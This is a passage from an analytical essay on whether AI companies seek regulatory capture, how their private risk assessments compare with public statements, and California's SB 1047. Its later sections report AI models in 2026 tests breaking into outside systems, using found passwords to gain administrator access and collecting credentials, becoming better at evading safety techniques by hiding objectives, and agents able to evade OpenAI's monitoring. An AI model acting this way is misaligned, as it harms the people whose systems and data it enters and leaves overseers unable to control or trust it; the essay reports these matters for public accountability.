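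OpenAI's other conduct does not fit the charge well. In June 2023 *Time* reported that the company had lobbied European officials to keep its general-purpose models out of the strictest category in the EU's AI Act. In May 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous. A company that wanted licensing to keep out competitors would have had little reason to drop the idea just as it became richer and better able to comply. Perhaps Altman never expected to get the agency and asked for it mainly to look responsible. That would fit Geoff Mulgan's complaint about companies that call for regulation in public and resist it in private, but it would not be an attempt to shut out smaller competitors.

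### The accusations against Anthropic

In 2025 the criticism turned to Anthropic. In June, Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, told reporters in Paris that Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, seemed to think AI was so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. On a podcast in July, Amodei called the claim that he wanted to control the industry an "outrageous lie". *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang* (Lichtenberg, 2025) also quotes Anthropic's statement that Amodei had advocated a national transparency standard that would cover Anthropic itself. Nvidia responded by condemning lobbying for "regulatory capture against open source". The companies were also quarrelling because Anthropic supported export controls on advanced chips, which Nvidia sells.

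That October, David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote that Anthropic was running a sophisticated strategy of regulatory capture based on fear-mongering. He blamed it for a rush of state laws that he said were damaging start-ups. Amodei replied that SB 53, which Anthropic had supported, exempted companies with revenue below $500 million, and that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers.

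The exemption is a good answer to Sacks, even though some of SB 53's lighter duties also apply to smaller frontier developers. The point about customers is weaker, because the claim is that safety rules would shut out start-ups that train models to compete with Anthropic's, not customers that build apps on them.

The argument resumed in August 2026, when the investor Gavin Baker said on a podcast co-hosted by Sacks that people he trusted had heard Amodei suggest Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. An Anthropic executive called this "complete and utter nonsense", though Sacks noted that Amodei had not directly addressed it himself. Amodei did answer the wider charge, according to *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (Kahn, 2026). He said Anthropic tried to make proposals that slowed down frontier companies and gave smaller competitors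 an advantage, and that many of the rules it favoured exempted firms below a certain revenue or training cost. He accepted that AI tends to concentrate economic power because powerful models need so much computing, but said this was very different from expecting only one or a few companies to survive.

Sacks was not persuaded. He wrote that any new agency would be "a DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences, and that models would be held up waiting for approval while China's developers carried on. This is a fair objection to licensing, but it is a weak objection to SB 53 because that law doesn't require developers to wait for approval.

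Kahn replies that restaurants face plenty of regulation, yet San Francisco still has more than 3,000 of them. He grants that big chains probably comply more easily. The comparison is somewhat weak for AI, because training a frontier model costs far more than opening a restaurant. His other example, the car industry, is closer to AI. It is concentrated and heavily regulated, but he argues that regulation is not the main reason for the concentration.

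The government has refused to write a licensing law but has still involved itself in model releases. When the White House intervened in 2026 over the release of Anthropic's Mythos model, it had no specific legal authority to block the model and no set thresholds for doing so, according to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime". The company subject to it in this case was Anthropic, which Sacks accuses of seeking protection. Informal control may be worse for competition than a published rule, because nobody can check whether officials treat friendly and unfriendly companies alike.

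### The charge in the autumn of 2026

As AI executives' warnings grew louder, so did the claim that safety rules would shut out smaller competitors. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026) called Amodei's fears convenient because they would crush his competition. Matt Stoller, who writes about monopoly, then published *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules* (2026) on 11 September, the day before Amodei called for a slowdown. It accused the executives of having "engineered a slow-motion panic", just as Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation in the trillions.

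Stoller thinks the AI companies are probably unprofitable, and points out that they compete with cheaper Chinese open-source models as well as with one another. They would therefore benefit from rules that kept the cheaper models out. Stoller may be too pessimistic about their finances. Kahn cites a Bloomberg report that Anthropic took in more than $11.5 billion in its latest quarter and had positive adjusted operating income. But a profitable company would still have a motive to keep competitors out, because it has more to protect.

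Within a week the complaint had come from both the right and the left. Coulter (2026) made it in *The American Conservative*, in *Give Us a Monopoly or Everyone Dies!* Noah (2026) wrote in *The New Republic*, in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, that Trump was foolish to say no regulation was needed, but that nobody should leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Noah's position is easier to defend, because one can distrust companies to write the rules without thinking that the danger is invented or that any rule they like must be a trap.

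Other critics think the rules Anthropic supports are too weak. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* argues that if the danger is as close as Amodei believes, starting with transparency laws and leaving binding ones for later is a "negligently risky bet". Merchant's *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future* calls a federal bill that Anthropic drafted in October 2026 "a bad joke".

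A safety rule can be too weak for the danger and still protect the leading company from competition. If a law only requires what that company already does, complying costs it almost nothing, while every competitor has to spend money to catch up. This is known as raising rivals' costs. It is the most plausible version of the charge against Anthropic, which had its own safety framework before any law required one. An exemption for small firms protects start-ups from this tactic, but not a large rival that has been less careful. The effect isn't necessarily bad for the public, since safety laws are usually meant to make careless companies meet the standard of careful ones.

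The proposed slowdown could keep the leading companies ahead, and no revenue threshold would prevent that. If governments capped how fast each company could improve, the leaders would keep their lead for as long as the cap lasted. Their followers could catch up if governments instead capped how capable any model could be, because the leaders would have to stop at that limit. The "speed limit" that Amodei suggested for self-improving AI could have either effect, depending on how governments wrote it.

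### What researchers have found about capture

Researchers who study regulatory capture have mostly worried about rules that are too weak. In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts, including one group interview. They spoke to congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, but did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI. They defined capture as a policy outcome that harms the public interest and results from industry influence. This definition excludes lobbying for a good rule and lobbying that fails.

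Most interviewees feared that industry would bring about weak regulation or none. Only three discussed companies using policy to affect competition, and two of them were doubtful. One said that moats were not yet a goal, because developers had not managed to turn their models into successful businesses. Another, an economist, said that regulatory barriers to entry were irrelevant "when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs". The third, a former congressional staffer, suspected large companies of wanting to write their existing practices into law so that competitors would have to match them. Most interviewees did not believe that the industry had already captured American AI policy, though many were uneasy about its influence.

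These are informed opinions from early 2024, before the United States, Britain or the EU was enforcing any of the rules for general-purpose AI. One of the reasons no longer holds, because the leading developers now have a business worth protecting. By August 2026, Anthropic was earning revenue at a rate of $65 billion a year, according to the Bloomberg report that Kahn cites. The economist's reason has held up better, because training a frontier model still takes a great deal of computing.

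Later evidence also points towards weak rules. In the news stories that Birhane and colleagues examined, most of the arguments used to justify capture opposed regulation. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central AI regulator, treats capture as a serious concern but notes that large technology firms have often turned existing rules to their advantage instead of seeking new ones. It adds that other groups might capture an AI regulator. Doctors, lawyers, universities and media companies stand to lose if AI does their work, and they could press an agency to hold it back, which would protect them from both large and small AI developers.

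Some scholars think AI regulation is especially easy for industry to capture. The philosopher Thomas Metcalf argued in 2025 that AI safety rules are vulnerable to capture, and Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, cites that work in a broader case against laws written for particular technologies. Following Stigler, Dickinson argues that a few large firms benefit from a badly designed technology law while its costs are spread thinly over everyone else, so the large firms end up shaping it. Agencies also lack expertise and have to ask the industry for it.

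Dickinson would rely mainly on general law about fraud, contracts and negligence, which has no thresholds for lobbyists to change and no forms for start-ups to fill in. But general law also favors large companies, because a company with a large legal department can outlast a small opponent in court. It also applies mostly after somebody has been hurt.

### Safety techniques as a way to avoid rules

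Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that companies use safety techniques to escape oversight, the reverse of the claim that they use safety fears to obtain it. Their framework comes from the legal scholar Tim Wu, who wrote in 2003 about how file-sharing programs weakened copyright law. Wu distinguished avoidance, which makes an existing law less burdensome or harder to enforce, from change, which alters the law itself.

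Their examples of avoidance mostly concern privacy. In 2018 Google and Mastercard used an encryption method to match online advertisements with purchases in shops, while telling the public that neither could see the other's personal data. The method did hide that data, but it also supported an argument that privacy laws did not cover the matching, because those laws apply to information about identifiable people. In 2021 Google told EU officials that techniques that keep data on users' devices would make it hard to comply with parts of the draft AI Act that required access to datasets.

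The argument about change bears more directly on catastrophic risk, and it centres on evaluations, the tests that developers run to find dangerous abilities. Companies describe these tests as rigorous when they build voluntary safety frameworks on them, but call the same science "nascent" when lawmakers propose binding rules. OpenAI did so in 2023. Anthropic did so in 2024, in a letter about SB 1047, and gave this as a reason "not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Companies then fund more research on evaluations, which makes the voluntary system look more credible and gives lawmakers another reason to wait.

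This is the closest parallel to the oil companies' tactics in the literature on capture. Yew and Judge cite a 2025 paper by Stephen Casper and colleagues, which compares calls for "evidence-based" AI policy with the way tobacco and fossil fuel interests delayed regulation by demanding more proof. However, the AI companies' two statements can both be true. A test may be reliable enough for a careful developer to add safeguards because of its results, but too unreliable for a court to use when deciding whether to fine a developer. Exxon's executives, by contrast, called climate models too poor to rely on after their own scientists had found otherwise. Yew and Judge don't show that anyone at OpenAI or Anthropic privately thought the evaluations were reliable enough for legal use.

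They argue only that a technique can protect people and weaken regulation at the same time, not that the techniques fail to protect people. This is Yandle's point again, with engineers as the Baptists. The claim is hard to disprove because nearly anything a company does for safety could also reduce the demand for rules.

### Open-weight models

The best remaining argument that safety rules would shut out smaller competitors concerns open-weight models. Their developers publish the weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training, so that anyone can download them. If a model runs only on the developer's computers, the developer can watch for misuse, cut off a customer or withdraw the model. It can't do any of this with downloaded copies, and other people can strip out their safeguards.

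A law might require developers to be able to shut down every copy of a model, or make them liable for whatever others did with altered versions. OpenAI and Anthropic could comply with their main products, but a developer of open-weight models could not, however much it spent, so the $2 million in the earlier example doesn't measure its burden. An exemption below $500 million in revenue would not help much either. Meta, which published the Llama models, earns far more than that, and if the law led it to stop publishing, exempt start-ups and universities would lose the models they had built on. Ng's complaint in 2023 was about this kind of harm, which Amodei's answer about thresholds doesn't address.

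In 2025 Amodei called the debate about open models a "red herring", because large language models are so opaque that publishing one is unlike publishing ordinary source code. In August 2026 he was more conciliatory and favoured "rules of the road" that leave room for open-weight models while addressing their particular risks. He also said that such models only partly prevent the concentration of power, since people still need computing resources to train and run them. This is true, but running a model costs far less than training one, so a firm that can download a good model can enter markets that would otherwise be closed to it.

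A heavier burden on open-weight developers may still be justified. If an open-weight model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, nobody could recall it, which would be a good reason for stricter rules. The marginal risk test that Bommasani and colleagues recommend would help distinguish this case from protectionism, because it measures what a model adds to what people can already do. Most open-weight models would pass easily. Safety and competition would conflict only for those near the frontier, where a strict rule would benefit companies with closed models even if the rule were right.

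Large companies have also sought exemptions for open models. In 2021, Google asked the EU to exempt open-source software from the AI Act, and the final law does so except in certain uses, such as those it classes as high-risk. The AI Alliance, whose members include Meta and IBM, asked for open-source exceptions throughout SB 1047. Some of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed said that companies had tried to stretch the EU's definition of open source. Yew and Judge note that Meta's disputed description of Llama as open source could let one of the world's largest companies use an exemption that lawmakers wrote with small developers in mind.

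## Whether companies' private risk assessments differ from their public ones

If a company measures a danger, people can compare the internal result with what it told the public, as Supran and colleagues did with Exxon's forecasts. It is harder to check why executives warn of extinction, and arguments about their motives tend to stall because nobody can see what an executive believes.

The comparison can turn up three kinds of gap. A contradiction is a public statement that the company's own findings show to be false. An omission is a finding that the company keeps private. An understatement is a published finding that makes the evidence sound weaker than it is. Only a contradiction meets the second part of the four-part test without further argument, because companies can have good reasons for leaving things out and an understatement can be literally true.

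### What former employees have revealed

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that the companies held "substantial non-public information" about what their systems could do, how well their safeguards worked and how likely various harms were. They said the companies had only weak obligations to share some of this information with governments and none to share it with civil society.

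The signatories asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism about risk, to create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent body, and to protect employees who go public after other channels fail. Six of the thirteen signed anonymously. Their letter is first-hand testimony that companies leave information about risk out of their public statements, but it describes no specific findings. Giving details would probably have broken the signatories' confidentiality agreements, so the lack of examples is weak evidence either way.

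Some former employees had been under stronger pressure to keep quiet. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked people who left to promise never to disparage the company, and that anyone who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who later helped organise the letter, refused, although he expected to lose about 85% of his family's wealth. Sam Altman said he had not known about the provision and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares. Piper then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI power over those shares, and the company released former employees from the promise soon afterwards.

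Altman's signature does not prove that he lied, because a chief executive may sign papers without reading every clause. The dispute was also about employment terms, not the dangers of AI. But the agreements discouraged the people best placed to expose a contradiction between the company's private and public risk assessments, so the fact that few have done so is weaker evidence that the assessments match.

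Those who did speak described specific failings. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, told a Senate subcommittee in September 2024 that for long periods he or hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed OpenAI's controls and stolen its most advanced models. In July 2024, *The New York Times* reported that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023. Executives told staff and the board, but not the public, reasoning that the hacker had taken no customer data. These clear omissions bear on safety because a thief who copies a model can remove its safeguards.

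Kokotajlo also told the newspaper that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 on users in India before a safety board it shared with OpenAI had approved the test. Microsoft denied this, then confirmed it. The false denial is one of the few real contradictions on record, though a press officer who had not checked could have issued it in good faith.

Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team on controlling superintelligent AI, resigned in May 2024, complaining that safety had come second to products. OpenAI had promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023. People familiar with the team told Fortune that it never received close to that much. If they were right, OpenAI misled the public about how hard it was working on a danger it openly acknowledged.

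The resignations of 2026 revealed less new information. Jacob Coxon accused Anthropic and OpenAI of recklessness, but the leaders of both companies had already described the danger in similar terms. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that people with secret information were already "shouting from the rooftops" that the situation was grim.

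### The papers from Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, sued the company and Altman in 2024 for allegedly abandoning its non-profit mission. The two sides have since released years of private emails and sworn testimony. Records like these did the most damage to the oil companies, so they are a good place to look for a contradiction between OpenAI's private and public risk assessments.

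The early emails mostly match what the founders said in public. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first. He added that their project would support regulation. That same year, he wrote on his blog that superhuman AI was a threat to humanity's existence.

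The founders were less frank about openness, which worried them more in private than they let on. OpenAI announced itself in December 2015 as a laboratory that would encourage its researchers to publish. Within a month Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, wrote to the other founders that it would be "totally OK to not share the science" as they got closer to building AI. He thought sharing everything was still the right strategy for a while, partly because it helped with recruitment. Musk answered "Yup". Sutskever also feared that publishing everything would help someone unscrupulous to build an unsafe system. The need to recruit gave the founders a practical reason not to voice such worries in public.

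In October 2025, Sutskever testified about the board's brief dismissal of Altman two years earlier. He confirmed writing a 52-page memo for the independent directors that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" to colleagues. Much of his material came from Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, and he admitted that he had not verified all of it. One episode, which the journalist Keach Hagey reported in 2025, does concern safety. Altman reportedly told Murati that OpenAI's lawyers saw no need for the safety board to review GPT-4 Turbo, but the company's top lawyer said he had given no such advice.

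A law firm that OpenAI hired to investigate the dismissal concluded that worries about product safety had not caused it. Even if Sutskever was right, the episode is unlike Exxon's. Exxon's scientists reported to managers who then misled the public, whereas Sutskever accused a chief executive of misleading his own colleagues and directors. If that happened at an AI company, the people legally in charge might not know enough for their public statements to contradict what they privately believed.

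The best-known documents from the case include no internal estimate of a danger that OpenAI denied in public. They deal mainly with money, control and the company's legal form, because the two sides were fighting over those issues.

### METR's inspection of Anthropic

Historians waited decades to compare Exxon's private papers with its public statements, but in 2026 Anthropic let outsiders make a similar comparison within weeks. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models, had staff at the company from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. METR's staff held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic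 gave it free use of its models.

The evaluators wanted to know how much faster Anthropic's models were improving, and how much of the speed-up came from AI doing the research. If AI speeds up the development of better AI, dangerous abilities may arrive before safeguards are ready.

METR's main estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. The estimate relied partly on an index that Anthropic uses to combine many test results into one score. Since October 2025, that score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the current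 acceleration, perhaps 80%, but called that judgement very uncertain.

Nobody outside Anthropic could have reproduced the estimate, because it included unreleased models. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could argue that, apart from one jump, the pace had not changed.

### How the August risk report understated the acceleration

On 14 August Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026), a 186-page account of the dangers from its models. Benzinga reported in *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) that Claude was by then writing a "large majority" of the code added to the company's products and internal systems. In the *Risk Report*, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but estimated that the pace had less than doubled.

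*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's private version was less definite than its public one. The central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private report implied a factor of 1.97.

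At that pace, Anthropic would make 1.97 years' worth of ordinary progress in a year, about eleven days short of two years. "Less than two" was therefore true, but the estimate was uncertain by far more than eleven days. A reader of the public report would have thought that Anthropic was safely below the twofold threshold, when its own staff thought it might already have crossed it. METR judged that the public version understated the acceleration and that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

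The line mattered because Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), treats a doubling of the pace of progress as a threshold for extra precautions. The doubling is measured against both the pace Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest pace it sustained without such help. It must also be plausible that automated research accounts for much of the doubling, and likely that the trend will bring still greater acceleration. Anthropic wrote these conditions itself and had revised the threshold since its previous risk report in February.

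In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of that date was low. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking that the company had not yet crossed it. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the project or see the unredacted report. Cotra read the November findings differently, writing in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that the company appeared to have crossed the threshold already.

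Anthropic understated how fast AI was advancing. How much danger followed from that pace is a separate dispute. Anthropic had also given METR the private version, which suggests it was not trying to hide the evidence, but most readers of the August report had only the milder wording.

METR's earlier reviews don't show consistent understatement. In March METR (2026) found that Anthropic had generally represented the evidence clearly in a report on whether one of its models might sabotage the company's work. In May, however, METR (2026) said that the February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research. METR said Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that had too few respondents and overly coarse questions, and had overlooked ways that research could speed up before AI fully automated it. In October Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed another part of the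 August report for METR. Anthropic could have vetoed or censored that review but did neither.

The August report also corrected an earlier mistake by disclosing that a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous requests, had left a gap unnoticed for eleven months. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on a security blog, explains that this made Anthropic's previous rating for known chemical and biological weapons too reassuring. The company's own staff had been misinformed along with the public, so this was an error rather than a contradiction between its private and public assessments. Mowshowitz wrote in a review of the report that Anthropic had volunteered alarming facts, though he added that this assumed it was not leaving out the worst.

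### The redactions and the announcement that followed

METR says at the start of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, and it listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. The evidence it could not discuss included forecasts of how future models would perform. Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

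The reason for the redactions is plausible, since a competitor who learned which research methods were working could copy them and speed up the race that Anthropic says it fears. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's business, and an outsider cannot tell how much of the missing evidence each reason would justify withholding. METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the question. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but preferred a censored report to none. He also endorsed Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the company, which would let legislators see the evidence without giving it to competitors.

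This omission is well documented, and it is unusual because the company let the reviewer say publicly that material had been left out. Exxon's critics had to discover for themselves that information was missing.

Anthropic's statements about the acceleration changed quickly that autumn, while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Zinner traced most of the changes by comparing versions of the company's prospectus, the document in which a company describes its business and risks to investors.

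| Date in 2026 | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|
| 14 August, risk report | Research is significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast |
| 26 October, prospectus | The company might not notice a large acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November, first amendment | It had failed to notice one in time before, and "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 9 November, system card for Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met the threshold, though the assessment is uncertain |
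| 10 November, second amendment | The company has met the threshold |

The last two positions are compatible. Anthropic based its decision on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, and its policy lets it count an expected doubling as well as an observed one. Waiting for measurements would mean acting late, because researchers have already finished the work behind a model by the time its test scores come in.

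Two days later Zinner could find no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The company had not named the future models it had in mind or said how much acceleration it expected, or when. The public therefore learned from an amended securities filing that Anthropic had passed its own warning threshold, and could not check the forecast behind that decision.

Anthropic had little to gain by hiding that it had crossed the threshold, though, because the consequences were mild. Earlier versions of its policy set out the safeguards required at each level of capability and committed the company to pause if it lacked them, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The current version calls for closer records of critical development work, more security research and systematic tests of whether models behave as intended. Anthropic also recommends stricter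 measures for the whole industry, but says it cannot commit to following them alone. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also named AI's growing role in building AI as his first concern when he called for a slowdown in September. His essays would have worried a reader more than the risk report.

### What the companies tell investors and legislators

Companies that sell shares in the United States must disclose whatever might hurt the investment, and investors can sue if they leave out something important. A prospectus is therefore a useful check on a company's other public statements, though fear of lawsuits also encourages companies to list every danger they can think of.

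In October Anthropic told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that people inside the company shared this concern. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company also said its models had become better at evading some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, so it might become less able to measure whether they behave as intended. It doubted that the whole insurance industry could cover a catastrophe. Risks took up 93 of the filing's 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's, according to Ortutay (2026) in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*.

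In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) nonetheless complained that the prospectus mentioned existential risk only briefly, treated the problem of controlling AI mostly as an ordinary engineering matter, and was "downplaying the danger quite a lot". Amodei has publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, and few investors would guess that estimate from a sentence about what advanced systems could do. Before the filing came out, *The State of AI* observed that a company that played down the risk would also have one of its own senior researchers contradicting it in public.

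If Mowshowitz is right, the prospectus understates the danger compared with what Amodei says in interviews. Exxon's gloomier statements, by contrast, were in technical papers that few people read, and its reassuring ones were in newspaper advertisements.

In July 2023 Amodei also warned a Senate subcommittee that within two or three years AI might enable many more people to carry out large biological attacks. He said that the longer-term threat from autonomous systems sounded like science fiction but was at least potentially real. His testimony was less vivid than the prospectus, which came three years later, but consistent with it.

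Altman was more evasive before the same subcommittee that May. Senator Richard Blumenthal read out his 2015 statement about the greatest threat to humanity's existence, suggested that he might have been thinking of jobs, and asked about his biggest nightmare. Altman talked about jobs and was fairly optimistic about them. Gary Marcus, another witness, told the senators that employment was not Altman's worst fear and that Altman had not said what was. Altman then said his worst fear was that the industry would cause significant harm to the world. He had said nothing false, and the senators had heard his 2015 statement, but without Marcus they might have concluded that he was mainly worried about employment.

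OpenAI has not offered a prospectus that could be compared with that testimony. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* that both companies filed for share sales in June 2026, in the same fortnight in which they called for a global slowdown. OpenAI later put off going public. Hearings are also the easiest part of both companies' lobbying to check, because anyone can read the transcripts, while there is no such record of what lobbyists say in a senator's office.

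### How the companies disclosed the break-ins of 2026

Several developers' models entered other organisations' systems during tests in 2026. A break-in is an event rather than a forecast, so it leaves less room for honest disagreement about what a company knew.

Anthropic disclosed four such incidents between 30 July and 9 September. In its September assessment, it said that the models had been told they were in a simulation but that a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. It judged their behaviour misaligned because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly.

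The company also told investors about the incidents. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that in one of them, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, collected more credentials, changed settings and opened someone's personal information. Anthropic said in the prospectus that it had found no evidence that the models pursued their own goals or tried to evade oversight. Taken alone, that sounds more reassuring than the September assessment, but both can be true because a model can do serious damage while single-mindedly doing what it was told.

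OpenAI's models carried out two hacks that summer. METR investigated how the agents behaved in one of them, which involved Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Meta and Google confirmed break-ins by their own models, according to CNN in August and The Indian Express in September.

The four companies admitted the incidents within the same summer and early autumn, which is quick by oil industry standards. Whether it was quick enough depends on when each company first knew and how soon it told the victims. Anthropic took almost six weeks from its first disclosure to its last. It may have been searching slowly through old records or been reluctant to publish, and we can't tell which from the dates alone. SB 53 now sets a deadline for reporting serious incidents to the state, so in future regulators should have better evidence than press releases.

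Companies can keep quiet about weak safeguards more easily than about break-ins. METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, spent three weeks testing the system that OpenAI used in July to monitor its own AI agents. METR reported in October that an agent could avoid the monitoring in several ways, and that OpenAI had not been monitoring one major kind of training when the tests began. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring. As at Anthropic, the public learned of the weakness because the company had let outsiders look for it.

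### How much the developers publish

Voluntary reviews cover only the companies that agree to them and the subjects those companies choose. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academics at Stanford and elsewhere compile, scores developers on 100 questions about what they make public. In the December 2025 edition, the average score fell to about 40 out of 100, from 58 the year before. The researchers had changed many of the questions and added new companies, which may explain part of the fall. IBM scored 95, while Midjourney and xAI, which is now SpaceX's AI division, scored 14. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were in the middle.

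Companies were most secretive about their training data, the computing power they used and what happened after people started using their models. A low score on the index mainly means that outsiders would struggle to notice any contradiction between a company's private and public risk assessments. The index doesn't measure honesty, since a company could score 14 without having said anything false, or publish a great deal and still distort the one finding that mattered.

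The public knows even less about automated AI research. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, found that public evidence on the subject depended almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies".

### How each gap compares with Exxon's

No one has yet documented a frontier AI developer establishing a serious danger through its own research and telling the public otherwise, as Exxon did. Microsoft's false denial about the test in India was short-lived and concerned a skipped procedure. OpenAI's unkept promise about computing power is more serious, but it concealed a lack of effort against a danger the company still described publicly.

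The understatement in Anthropic's August report is well documented but small compared with Exxon's. Anthropic published a true figure that sounded safer than its private view, and METR, which it had invited in, corrected the impression 83 days later. Exxon's executives contradicted their own scientists for decades.

AI developers compare least favorably with oil companies in what they withhold. Exxon published much of its climate research in journals, and any university with a computer and temperature records could study the same question. Outsiders can't measure an unreleased model, or find out how much of a company's research AI is doing, unless the company lets them. The need to protect secrets from competitors may justify some of this secrecy, but the public still depends more on the developers' word than it ever did on Exxon's.

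Most of the detailed evidence concerns Anthropic, because it let outsiders read its private report and publish their views on it. Google, Meta and OpenAI have allowed narrower inspections, including METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of AI agents inside those three companies and Anthropic. SpaceX did not take part. A developer that allows no outside reviewers and publishes little will have a cleaner record than Anthropic's, even if its private risk assessments differ from its public ones.

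## SB 1047 and the companies' opposition to it

Outsiders found the weak points in Anthropic's risk report and OpenAI's monitoring because both companies let them look. In 2024 California's legislature tried to require outside checks. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February. The Assembly passed it on 28 August by 49 votes to 15, according to his office's *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, and the Senate gave its final approval the next day. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

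Critics who compare AI developers to oil companies cite SB 1047 more than anything else, because several companies that had promised to test their models for catastrophic risks then opposed making those tests a legal requirement. The comparison with Exxon holds only if the companies also misled legislators about the danger.

### What the bill required

The final version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, at a computing cost above $100 million. It also covered any model made by fine-tuning (further training) a covered model, if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency would have updated the operation thresholds, but the dollar thresholds could have changed only with inflation.

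The bill covered "critical harms", which included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. They also included harm on that scale from a model that acted with little human oversight in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Harm did not count if the model had only supplied information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

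A developer's main duties followed the life of a model:

- Before training, it had to protect the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol describing its tests, its safeguards and the conditions for a shutdown.
- Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests.
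- Each year from 2026, it had to hire an independent auditor. A senior officer also had to send the attorney general a signed statement of compliance.
- Within 72 hours of learning about a safety incident, it had to report it to the attorney general.

If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, SB 1047 would have barred the developer from releasing the model or using it internally for much beyond training and testing. The developer would have made that judgement itself, without needing a licence. It would have had to publish its safety protocol and audit reports, with redactions for trade secrets and public safety, and the attorney general could have read the full versions. This would have let a state official compare what a company wrote privately with what it told the public, which outsiders can now do only if the company invites them.

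Employees could tell the attorney general or the labor commissioner that their company was breaking the act, or that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm even if nobody had broken a law. The second protection addressed a complaint in the *Right to Warn* letter of June 2024 that ordinary whistleblower laws cover illegal conduct, but no law yet covered many of the risks that worried the signatories.

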